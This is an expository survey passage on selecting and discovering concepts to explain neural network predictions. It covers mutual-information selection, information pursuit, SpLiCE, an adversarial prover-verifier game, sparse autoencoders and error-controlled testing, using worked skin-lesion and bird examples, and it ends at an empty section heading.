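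Suppose half of all lesions are malignant. A clinic supplies 60% of the images, and its staff lay a ruler beside every malignant lesion and no others. Patients supply the other 40% as phone photographs. Half of the lesions in these photographs have a ruler beside them, whatever the diagnosis. A model predicts "malignant" exactly when it detects a ruler, so it is right about all of the clinic images and half of the phone photographs. Irregular borders agree with the diagnosis in 90% of lesions, and the exceptions are unrelated to the rulers or the source of the image. The table gives each concept's mutual information with the three targets, in bits.

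| Concept | Correct diagnosis | Model's prediction | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ruler | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

"Irregular border" would come first on a list for teaching diagnosis, "ruler" on a list for explaining the model, and "phone photograph" on a list for finding its faults. Most selection methods use the true labels as their target. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks do too, and Teneggi and Sulam point out that the bottlenecks' weights therefore describe how the true label depends on the concepts. A user who wants to explain a model can run most selection methods on the model's predictions instead of the true labels.

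### Why the best list is hard to find

Let V be the vocabulary, T the target and C_S the values of the concepts in a list S. The problem is to find the list S of k concepts from V that maximises

I(C_S; T).

The CUB bird photographs have 312 labelled attributes, which can form about 2 × 10¹⁸ different lists of ten. Nobody can try them all, so practical methods choose attributes without testing every list.

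The simplest shortcut is to rank the concepts by their individual information and keep the top k, but this can select the same property more than once. Suppose "irregular border" and "uneven outline" are two names for one property, which agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of lesions and carries 0.28 bits of information about it. "Several colours" agrees with the diagnosis in 70% of lesions and carries 0.12 bits. Keeping the top two concepts selects both names for the border, which together still carry only 0.28 bits. One border concept and "several colours" together carry 0.35 bits if they disagree with the diagnosis independently of each other.

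A greedy method avoids such repetitions by starting with the most informative concept and then adding whichever concept contributes most beyond those already chosen. However, it can miss concepts that are informative only in combination. For example, let A and B be two independent tosses of a fair coin, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them lands heads (Y = A xor B). A third concept, D, agrees with Y 60% of the time, and its errors are random. Knowing A alone leaves the chance of Y = 1 at 50%, so A carries 0 bits about Y, and so does B. D carries 0.029 bits, so the greedy method chooses it first. Given D, neither A nor B adds anything by itself, so the method has no basis for choosing either, even though A and B together determine Y and carry 1 bit.

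The score that was high whenever a lesion differed in colour from the surrounding skin had the same structure. The ruler example is a milder case. "Ruler" and "irregular border" each carry no information about the model's errors, but together they carry 0.36 bits, more than "phone photograph" does. When the ruler and the border point to different diagnoses, the model has usually erred by relying on the ruler.

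Even with the right pair of concepts, a predictor does worse if it can't combine them. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) gave two predictors perfect information about the shapes and colours in artificial images. The task was to find images with either an orange square or a blue circle. A linear predictor was right 76.6% of the time and a small neural network 95.3%. Usable information is therefore a better criterion than mutual information when choosing concepts for a linear predictor.

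Long lists of concepts also make the information hard to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so in a set of 1,000 images, almost every image could have its own combination. The list would then seem to determine the target perfectly, even if the two were unrelated.

### Selecting one question at a time

Information pursuit chooses a separate list of concepts for each input. Geman and Jedynak introduced it in 1996. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) used it to build classifiers that predict only from the answers to user-supplied questions, such as "Does the bird have a yellow belly?".

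1. The algorithm selects the question whose answer has the most mutual information with the label.
2. It obtains the answer for the input at hand.
3. It considers only inputs that share all the answers so far, and selects the question that is most informative about the label within this group.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one label is probable enough or the remaining questions are almost uninformative. It then predicts the most probable label.

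Suppose there are four equally common bird species, two that live at sea and two that live in forests. Only the sea birds have webbed feet. One sea bird is the only species with a yellow bill, and one forest bird is the only species with a red crown. Asking about webbed feet gives 1 bit of information and asking about either of the other concepts gives 0.81 bits, so the algorithm starts with webbed feet. It continues with the bill if the answer is yes and the crown if the answer is no. Two questions are enough to identify any of the species, whereas a fixed list would need all three concepts.

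Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average to predict the label almost as well as the full input does. Finding it is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for large problems. Information pursuit is a greedy approximation, and how close it comes to the best strategy with an ordinary vocabulary is an open question. They proved that it needs at most one extra question on average if the allowed questions include every yes-or-no question whose answer the label determines. For 200 equally common species, that is an average of at most 8.6 questions. But these include questions like "Is this one of the following 100 species?", which isn't about a named concept.

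The stopping rule partly protects against the xor problem, because the algorithm stops only after the available information has stayed low for several questions in a row. In the example with A, B and D, it would ask about D, then make an arbitrary choice between A and B, and the other one would then carry 0.97 bits. With 312 attributes, however, an arbitrary choice would rarely fall on A or B.

The 2022 version had to learn the joint distribution of all answers and labels, which was slow. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced this step with two neural networks. One uses the answers so far to select the next question, and the other predicts the label. They trained both networks to make the prediction after one more answer as accurate as possible, first on random sets of answers and later on sets that the first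 network produced. They proved that an ideal solution selects the same questions as information pursuit, so the new version is greedy too. For handwritten digits, it reduced the time per question from 47 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

On simulated patients with 200 possible diseases and 328 possible symptoms, the faster version identified the disease in 68.1% of cases after 20 questions, compared with 55.6% and 54.8% for two earlier methods. On a medical dataset with only about 500 training cases, it did slightly worse than the best earlier method (70.6% compared with 72.6%). The faster version also identified a photograph of a Laysan albatross with over 99% confidence after 14 questions, beginning with the shape of the bill. Some explanations are much longer. The 2022 version needed about 199 questions on average to identify the topic of a news article, far more than the maximum of 32 concepts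 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

Both papers assume that the question set is sufficient, meaning that two inputs with the same answers to every question also have the same label probabilities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the need to find such a set limits the approach. *IP-CRR* (2025) later applied the approach to chest radiology reports, and *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) applied it to medical images.

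### Lists from language models and learned lists

A language model can propose the candidate concepts. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), GPT-3 generated questions, CLIP answered them for each image, and information pursuit selected among them. This removes the need for people to label the concepts in each image. But a language model that receives only the names of the classes proposes what people usually write about them. It might suggest "irregular border" for melanoma, but the class names contain no information about one clinic's habit of putting rulers beside malignant lesions.

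Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) learned the list of concepts from the training data in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*. They collected about 300,000 candidate phrases from language models and represented each by its CLIP text vector. The method starts with a list of fewer than 1,000 phrases and represents each place on the list by a point in CLIP's feature space. Training moves these points to improve the predictions, and each point always stands for the candidate phrase nearest to it. The method updates the list once after every four updates of the two information-pursuit networks. It converts CLIP's scores to yes-or-no answers, because graded scores would contain information beyond whether the concept is present.

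On all six image datasets, the learned lists led to more accurate predictions than lists of the same length from a language model. Accuracy was 95.1% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 10 questions per image, and 74.5% on the 200 bird species in CUB with 100 questions. The method was still less accurate than a network that used CLIP's representations directly.

Kolek and colleagues also compared their method with concept bottleneck models. On CIFAR-100, it reached 68.0% accuracy, against 67.4% for LaBo, a bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model, and 56.0% for a post-hoc bottleneck. This comparison used 823 questions and graded answers. That many scores can preserve much of a representation even if they come from meaningless directions, so the result doesn't show that the learned list is a better short summary.

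An example from Kolek and colleagues shows a weakness of choosing concepts by how informative they are. For a photograph of a jellyfish, the questions included whether the image showed "spaghetti-like strands", an anemone and something like a UFO. CLIP answered yes to all three. The strands are tentacles, and the jellyfish's bell does resemble a UFO, but the image contains no anemone. The wrong answer was still useful because it narrowed the options to jellyfish and sea anemones. Training rewards answers that help to predict the label, whether or not they are true. A phrase can therefore be chosen even though its vector represents something else, and the explanation would then mislead a user about what the image shows. Kolek and colleagues attribute such errors to CLIP and call for more reliable ways of answering the questions.

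### Describing a representation in words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, chose concepts without any task in mind. Their method finds a few words whose vectors add up to an image's CLIP representation, so the words are chosen to match the representation rather than the label or the prediction.

The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after the removal of near-duplicates. The collection is the one on which most versions of CLIP trained, so the vocabulary should cover much of what CLIP could have learned. Let h be the image's representation, C the matrix whose columns are the word vectors, and w a list of weights, one per word. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the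 objective as minimising

‖h − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the representation and the weighted sum of word vectors. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes most weights to zero. Bhalla and colleagues also require that no weight is negative, because few words have a clear opposite ("minus tiger" means nothing). They recommend settings that leave about 10 to 30 words per image.

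The words with the highest concept scores are not always the ones that together best reproduce a representation, because several may be near-synonyms. Suppose an image has the representation (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the vectors for "dog", "puppy" and "grass" are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0, 0.44) and (0, 1, 0). The scores are 0.8 for "dog", 0.72 for "puppy" and 0.6 for "grass", so the top two words are "dog" and "puppy". But 0.8 × "dog" plus 0.6 × "grass" reproduces the representation exactly, so "puppy" isn't needed.

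Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions under which such a description is possible:

- Each image contains few concepts.
- CLIP encodes these concepts and ignores details such as lighting.
- The representation is a weighted sum of the concepts' vectors.
- The image and text encoders give matching vectors for the same concept.

The researchers don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The last condition fails in practice because image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so the method first subtracts each group's average from its vectors. To check the third condition, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's representation with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate representations. The best weights were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.45 for ImageNet photographs. However, the cosine similarity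 between this sum and the combined image's representation was only 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained.

The main results show a similar gap. When the researchers replaced CLIP's representations with reconstructions from words, classification accuracy stayed close to the original, but the reconstructions had low cosine similarity to the original representations. The researchers conclude that the words capture the meaningful content and leave out the rest. The accuracy results support this for the classes they tested, but the words may omit properties that matter for another task and are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the outline of a lesion.

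The method doesn't need a task, so it can find associations that nobody thought to look for. In CIFAR-100, it showed that "woman" and "swimwear" were correlated, because many photographs of women were of women in swimwear.

### Selecting concepts against an opponent

Turan and colleagues train three networks, called Merlin, Morgana and Arthur. For each image, a fixed encoder scores every concept in the vocabulary. Merlin selects a few concepts to help Arthur predict the class, and Morgana selects the same number to mislead Arthur. Arthur predicts the class from the selected concepts' scores alone, or abstains. Arthur's training loss is (1 − γ) times the loss on Merlin's selection plus γ times the loss on Morgana's, so a higher γ puts more weight on resisting Morgana. After training, only Merlin and Arthur are used.

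Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from using the selected concepts as a code for the class. Without her, Merlin could select "sky" for every cat and "road" for every dog, whatever the images contained, and Arthur could learn to read the class from the selection. The concepts themselves would then explain nothing. With Morgana in the game, Arthur would be penalized for relying on this code, because she could select "sky" for a dog and lead him to answer "cat".

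For photographs, Merlin selected 32 words and phrases per image from a SpLiCE-style vocabulary of 10,000. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of two bottleneck models, one with a linear head and the other with a non-linear head. The last column gives Arthur's accuracy with all 10,000 scores, before the game began. COCOLogic is a set of photographs whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in them.

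| Dataset | Linear bottleneck | Non-linear bottleneck | Merlin's 32 concepts | All 10,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.4% | 81.4% |

Arthur gave a wrong answer to Morgana's selection for about 2% of images on COCOLogic and less than 0.1% on the other two. But the higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may not come from the game, because the bottlenecks received SpLiCE's sparse weights, while Merlin could choose from the full set of similarity scores, which contain more information. Restricting Arthur to 32 concepts lowered his accuracy by about 3 to 10 points (last column).

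#### What the guarantee means

The theory behind the game, by Wäldchen and colleagues (2024), connects Arthur's errors to the information in Merlin's selections. For one class against all others, let e_c be Arthur's error rate with Merlin's selections and e_s his error rate with Morgana's. The precision of Merlin's selections is the probability that another image with the same values for the selected concepts also has the same label. If the class and the rest are equally common, the theory gives

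precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r·e_s / (1 − e_c + r·e_s), with r = κ/α.

Here α measures Morgana's skill at finding convincing concepts relative to Merlin's. The constant κ measures how far convincing concepts can be concentrated in a few images of one class while being spread over many images of the other. Merlin's selections then provide, on average, at least 1 − H(precision) bits of information about the label, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

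Suppose e_c is 5% and e_s is 1%. With κ = α = 1, the precision is at least 0.94 and the information is at least 0.67 bits out of 1. But when Merlin selects 32 concepts, κ could be as high as 32, which would lower the guaranteed minimums to 0.70 for precision and 0.12 bits for information. Turan and colleagues say that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they didn't calculate the bound for their experiments. The precision can't be measured directly either, because two images almost never have exactly the same continuous CLIP scores.

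The guarantee also applies only to the concepts supplied. If "ruler" is missing from the vocabulary, Merlin cannot select it. Merlin may also select "irregular border" because its scores help Arthur, even if those scores track something other than irregular borders. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy concept scores make the explanations harder to understand and that the concepts may differ from what experts mean by the same words.

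Their experiments with misleading training data show another limit of selecting concepts by how informative they are. In artificial scenes, they paired a class with an irrelevant property, such as the colour grey, in the training images but not in the test images. When every training image had this association, accuracy in the three-class version fell from 99.4% on images similar to the training set to 94.2% on the test images, slightly below the non-linear bottleneck's 95.0%. When 1% of the training images lacked the association, test accuracy rose to 97.1%, against 94.8% for the bottleneck. A shortcut that always works in the available data is informative by any measure, so distinguishing it from a concept that belongs to the task requires data in which the shortcut fails.

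### Whether the chosen concepts are encoded

None of these methods fully checks that a model encodes the selected concepts. When people supply the answers, information pursuit can show that bill shape is informative about a bird's species, but not that any encoder represents bill shape. When CLIP supplies the answers or scores, Kolek et al. and Turan et al. assume that the vector for each phrase represents the concept it names.

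SpLiCE comes closest to checking whether the chosen concepts are represented in the model, because a word's vector has to help reconstruct the image's representation. A vocabulary that describes nothing in the representation would leave a large reconstruction error. But a word's vector can also encode things that often appear with the concept it names, so the word can improve the reconstruction even if the image doesn't show that concept.

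Before selecting concepts, a user can remove phrases whose vectors fail the earlier checks. Checking a vocabulary of 15,000 phrases is too much work, so the user could instead select a shorter list, check the phrases on it, and repeat the selection without the ones that fail.

A user also needs separate images for selecting phrases and for testing them. Among 1,000 phrases unrelated to a model's prediction, about 50 will look significant at the 5% level by chance. If the user picks the 20 strongest and tests them again on the same images, all 20 will pass, whereas only about one would pass on new images.

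### The case for uninformative concepts

An auditor wants to know whether a model's predictions depend on a patient's sex or the type of scanner, even if the concept is uninformative. Choosing concepts by how informative they are about the diagnosis would leave out the ones that shouldn't affect the predictions. For example, if scanner type is unrelated to the disease, it carries 0 bits about the correct answer, and any dependence of the predictions on it is a possible fault.

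Using the prediction as the target doesn't fully solve this. Suppose two types of scanner are equally common, and a model flags 50% of the patients from one and 60% of those from the other. A hospital would want to know about this difference, but scanner type carries only 0.007 bits of information about the prediction, so it would rank far below most medical signs. An ordinary statistical test on about 800 images would usually detect the difference.

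A method that avoids repetition can also drop a concept because another one gives much of the same information. On chest x-rays, for example, visible breast tissue strongly indicates a patient's sex. Once "breast tissue" is on the list, "sex" adds little, so the method may drop it, and a reader could conclude that sex played no role.

Teneggi and Sulam argue that users should be free to choose their own concepts because different people need different explanations. In medicine, for example, physicians, patients, model developers and regulators may each want to use different concepts. They regard building informative vocabularies as a separate, complementary line of research. In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also argue that what counts as interpretable depends on the user. The user chooses the vocabulary, and their method automates only the choice of questions from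 it.

When people choose concepts freely, they can't ask about one that hasn't occurred to them. This is a serious problem for a list meant to summarise how a model works, since the summary will be wrong if it leaves out the ruler. Such a list should be short and free of repetition, and its completeness indicates how much it misses. The problem is less serious for a list of questions. An auditor who asks about sex and scanner type doesn't claim to have described the whole model, so the answers can be correct even if the list explains almost none of the model's predictions. Each question does need labels or scores that represent the concept, and enough images to detect a dependence that would matter.

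Separate lists work better for a user who needs both a summary and answers to fixed questions. With three questions and α = 0.05, the first concept that Teneggi and Sulam's procedure declares important must reach a wealth of 60. Adding the three questions to a summary of 20 concepts raises that threshold to 460, so a weak dependence on scanner type takes longer to detect. The conditional test could also miss a dependence on sex if "breast tissue" is among the other 22 concepts.

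## Do concepts taken from the model serve better than the user's?

An auditor who never thinks of rulers won't put "ruler" on a concept list. Concept discovery avoids this problem by taking concepts from the model's own representations. It usually has four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the encoder and collect their representations.
2. Find a set of directions whose weighted sums approximately reproduce the representations.
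3. For each direction, look at the inputs that have the largest weights on it.
4. Name what these inputs have in common.

The directions describe how the model's representations vary, so there is less reason to doubt that the model encodes the concepts in an explanation. Those concepts may still not be informative for the task, because the first two steps don't take the task into account. The fourth step also has the same problem as before, because the name is somebody's guess.

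### Factoring representations into directions

One common technique is non-negative matrix factorisation. The user stacks the representations of n images into a matrix A, with one row per image and one column for each of the d entries. The method then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries, U with n rows and W with d rows, that minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖².

Each column of W is a direction, and each row of U gives the amounts of these directions in one image.

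Suppose three images have the representations (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) reproduce them exactly. The first representation is 2 times the first direction, the second equals the second direction, and the third is the sum of the other two representations. If the first and third images show wheels and the second doesn't, the user might name the first direction "wheels".

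Without the ban on negative entries, the directions (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) would also be allowed. They reproduce all three images exactly, but the second image then contains −0.5 of the second direction, and neither direction corresponds to wheels. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised discovery of meaningful concepts is ill-posed without suitable assumptions.

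A sparse autoencoder makes a different assumption, that each input contains only a few of many possible concepts. For a representation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and b_enc to minimise

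‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The second term penalizes the sum of the feature values. SpLiCE has a similar objective, but its directions are fixed word vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions, and it can have more of them than the feature space has dimensions.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional space has the learned directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The representation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. The feature values add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the second, which uses only one feature.

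Another version, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features for each input. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) compared several versions on CLIP. TopK left 17% of the variance in the image representations unexplained with K = 64 and 1.1% with K = 256. Their own version, which trains with many values of K at once, left 0.7% unexplained. But about 17% of its features were active for an average image. Even in the smallest autoencoder they studied, which had 4,096 features, that is roughly 700 active features per image, far above Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32 concepts.

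### Good reconstruction can change the prediction

A factorisation can reproduce a model's representations closely and still lose information that the classification head uses. Bhusal and colleagues point out that factorisation favours high-variance directions, which may not distinguish the classes. Even a small reconstruction error can change the prediction if the head gives it a large weight.

Bhusal and colleagues took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced their representations with reconstructions. With CRAFT, an earlier discovery method, the network recognised only 40% of the images in the class "train". Their own method, FACE, adds a second term to the objective:

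½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(g(A) ‖ g(UWᵀ)).

Here g gives the head's class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities after reconstruction differ from the original ones. If the divergence for an image is 0.02, no class probability has changed by more than 10 percentage points. With FACE, the network still classified every image correctly. This test favours FACE because FACE trains its directions to preserve the predictions.

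The added term can change the explanation. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT ranked a "head" concept highest, while FACE ranked fur highest. But preserving the predictions doesn't show which directions are right. In the example with wheels, both pairs of directions reproduce the representations exactly, so the model's predictions are the same for both.

### The name is still a guess

A large autoencoder has too many features for people to name by hand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual automatic method. A language model reads texts for which a feature is high and texts for which it is low, and proposes a concept that distinguishes them. To check the proposal, a language model labels more texts by whether they contain the concept, and the researchers measure how well these labels agree with the feature's values.

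For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and names the autoencoder's features using CLIP's text vectors for a large vocabulary. It then builds a bottleneck model from the named features. The method is convenient, but each name is only as reliable as the text vector used to choose it.

Names based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. Suppose a feature is active for 1,000 skin images, and the 20 that activate it most strongly all show rulers, so the user names it "ruler". If only 300 of the 1,000 images show a ruler and the rest show other straight edges, the name is wrong for 70% of them. Examples drawn from the feature's whole range of activation would reveal the mistake.

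Zaigrajew and colleagues identified and verified over 120 concepts in CLIP. This leaves the great majority of the autoencoder's features without a verified name.

### Finding concepts that the user can already name

A user who already has a concept in mind can train an ordinary probe on labels instead of using a discovered feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, using representations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on up to 128 of them.

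They then tried several kinds of probe on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered average accuracy on new data, and they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks. The researchers expected autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tried small training sets, rare classes and wrong labels, but found no average gain in any of these cases. In eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

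Peng and colleagues explain this by the data-processing inequality. The autoencoder computes its features from the representation, so the features can't contain more information about a concept than the representation does. The features could still have increased the usable information, but the experiments showed no such benefit on average.

The features' labels did help to diagnose a problem with one probe, which was meant to detect the phrase "living room". One of its eight features was labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When the researchers kept only the feature for mentions of living rooms, the probe's AUROC on the altered texts rose by 0.024. They concluded that the probe for another task, recognising politicians, needed all eight features.

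*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting a concept and for steering, which means changing a model's internal state so that its response contains the concept. Each task used 500 concepts, and the supervised methods received 144 examples per concept. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a response without the concept scored 0 even if it was fluent and followed the instruction.

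Wu and colleagues found that taking the difference between the average representations of positive and negative examples was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the autoencoders if the labels were accurate.

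The labels and the choice of features may have been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label the features and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common finetuning method. They call this a partial rebuttal, but the autoencoder did well with the kind of supervision that discovery was supposed to make unnecessary.

### One concept, many features

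In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and controlled how often two of these properties occurred together. For each property, they measured how strongly the best single autoencoder feature correlated with the label. Ordinary probes did better than every autoencoder until the correlation between the two properties exceeded 0.9. They therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows which concepts to look for.

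A simple classifier could recover the concepts almost perfectly from all the autoencoders' features together, and most features responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. A classifier generally needed about ten of these features to reach its full accuracy.

A conditional test of importance can miss a concept that is split across several features. If ten features share the information about "irregular border", the test may find none of them important, even though the prediction depends on the border.

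The penalty on feature values can cause a related problem called absorption. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "animal", (0, 1) stands for what is specific to dogs, and a photograph of a dog has the representation (1, 1). Describing the photograph with both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce a "dog" feature that includes "animal", and the "animal" feature stays at zero for dogs. A user who examined the strongest examples of the "animal" feature would see cats, horses and birds but no dogs, name it "animal", and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals.

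Discovered concepts can also change when a researcher retrains the autoencoder. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained with different random starting values or settings often learned different sets of features. An auditor can test the same user-defined concept before and after a model update, but with discovered concepts, a difference between the two versions may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

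Mueller and colleagues also steered the best feature for each concept, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. They defined selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others, and measured these changes with probes at the model's last layer. The table gives the averages for autoencoders trained on data in which the two properties were weakly correlated. The third version learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

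| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on feature values | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the changes in the other concepts added up to four times the intended change. That total covers seven to nine other properties, so each side effect could still be smaller than the intended effect. Such a large change to a feature may also have pushed the representations outside their normal range. Even so, the side effects were not apparent from the correlational measures, in which the features had looked well separated.

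### Finding concepts that the user didn't think of

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern known concepts. Detection and steering start from a concept that somebody has named. Probes and prompts already handle these tasks well, but they are less suited to listing candidate concepts for a question like "What makes readers click on a headline?". Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the user doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar.

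Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that the same five researchers published earlier in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the vector for each text into features.
2. A statistical model, such as a regression that sets most weights to zero, selects the features that best predict a target.
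3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that don't activate it, and writes a hypothesis.

For headlines, the features included protests, economic inequality and direct requests. Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Step 2 connects the features to the task, which ordinary reconstruction does not do. If the target is a model's prediction instead of the number of clicks, the same steps produce hypotheses about the model.

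The second step can also account for what the user already knows. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* selects features that predict the target given other variables the researcher chooses. For a skin-lesion model, the researcher could choose the ABCDE concepts, and the method would select features that improve prediction beyond them, such as a ruler in the image.

An unreliable feature does less harm when it is used to suggest a concept than when it is used to detect one. Once it has suggested "ruler", the user can discard the feature and have people label the images for rulers, which gives the global test the protection of human labels. The test again needs images that were not used to select the feature. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes its features from an autoencoder trained on a separate collection of texts and then tests them formally on the data of interest.

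Discovery can also find steps that nobody would have listed. Peng and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line. Experiments that altered the features supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme.

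The new chess concepts that *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* took from AlphaZero were unfamiliar in a stronger sense. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains that such concepts can concern a sequence of positions, although linear probes can still find them. For example, a plan only becomes visible over several moves, whereas a single position shows whether White has both bishops. Teaching the concepts to grandmasters with puzzles avoided having to name them. A student who solves new puzzles of the same kind has learned something usable, even if it has no name. But teaching a concept takes far more effort than labeling it, so this approach suits a few concepts, not thousands of features.

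### Controlling errors without a user's list

A search through thousands of features will find some that look important by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* addresses this with a procedure called CUTTIE, which tests a network's units (its neurons) first and names them afterwards. In each layer, it works as follows:

1. On one set of inputs, CUTTIE groups units with correlated scores into a tree. The whole layer is at the top, and single units are at the bottom.
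2. On new inputs, it tests whether a cluster of units carries information about the target beyond the rest of the layer.
3. If the test rejects independence, CUTTIE tests the two smaller clusters within that cluster. Otherwise it goes no further down that branch.

The threshold depends on cluster size. In a layer of 32 units with α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of eight needs 0.0125 and a single unit needs 0.0016. If the individual tests are valid, the probability of any false rejection in the tree is at most 5%. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, which is a less strict criterion.

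The tree partly solves the problem of splitting. When two units detect the same pattern, each adds little information to the other, but the pair adds information to the rest of the layer. In a simulation with 32 units, the researchers correlated some of the patterns at 0.9. CUTTIE located the information in almost every such pair at all sample sizes, while separate tests of single units needed at least 2,000 inputs. The false rejection rate stayed close to 5%. Ranking units by the average size of their scores selected at least one wrong unit in almost every run.

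CUTTIE can score a unit by its activation, which shows what the unit detects, or by its relevance, which estimates how much the rest of the network uses the unit for each output. In the basic simulation, with relevance scores, CUTTIE selected only the units that were both informative and used. In a harder version, the network also used some uninformative units whose patterns occurred together with those of informative, unused units. With enough data, CUTTIE selected these uninformative units too, as proxies for the informative, unused ones.

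The real application was a network that takes 512-letter stretches of DNA from zebrafish embryos and predicts how accessible the DNA is in 12 cell types. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in five layers. The researchers compared the pattern each unit responds to with a database of known motifs, short sequences where regulatory proteins bind. Several first-layer units matched the motifs of proteins with known roles in the relevant cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm. The network had received no information about motifs, so the matches are good evidence that it had learned biologically meaningful patterns.

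The error guarantee covers the selection of the 112 units but not the names of their motifs, as the researchers acknowledge. CUTTIE tests whether a unit is informative about the measured accessibility, while Teneggi and Sulam's tests concern the model's prediction. A unit could therefore affect the network's predictions and still fail CUTTIE's test because it is uninformative about real cells.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies another technique, knockoffs, to autoencoder features. The method creates a copy of each feature that relates to the other features as the original does but adds no information about the target. It then fits one model to the originals and copies together, and subtracts each copy's importance from its original's. For an irrelevant feature, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative differences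 gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. If 100 features have differences above 0.2 and five have differences below -0.2, for example, the estimated share of false discoveries is (5 + 1)/100, or 6%.

This guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, much as Teneggi and Sulam's conditional test requires knowing the distribution of concept scores. A practical version draws the copies from a normal distribution. Sparse features are zero for most inputs, so they aren't normally distributed, and copies drawn this way may differ from the originals in ways unrelated to the target.

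### What a discovery score says about interventions

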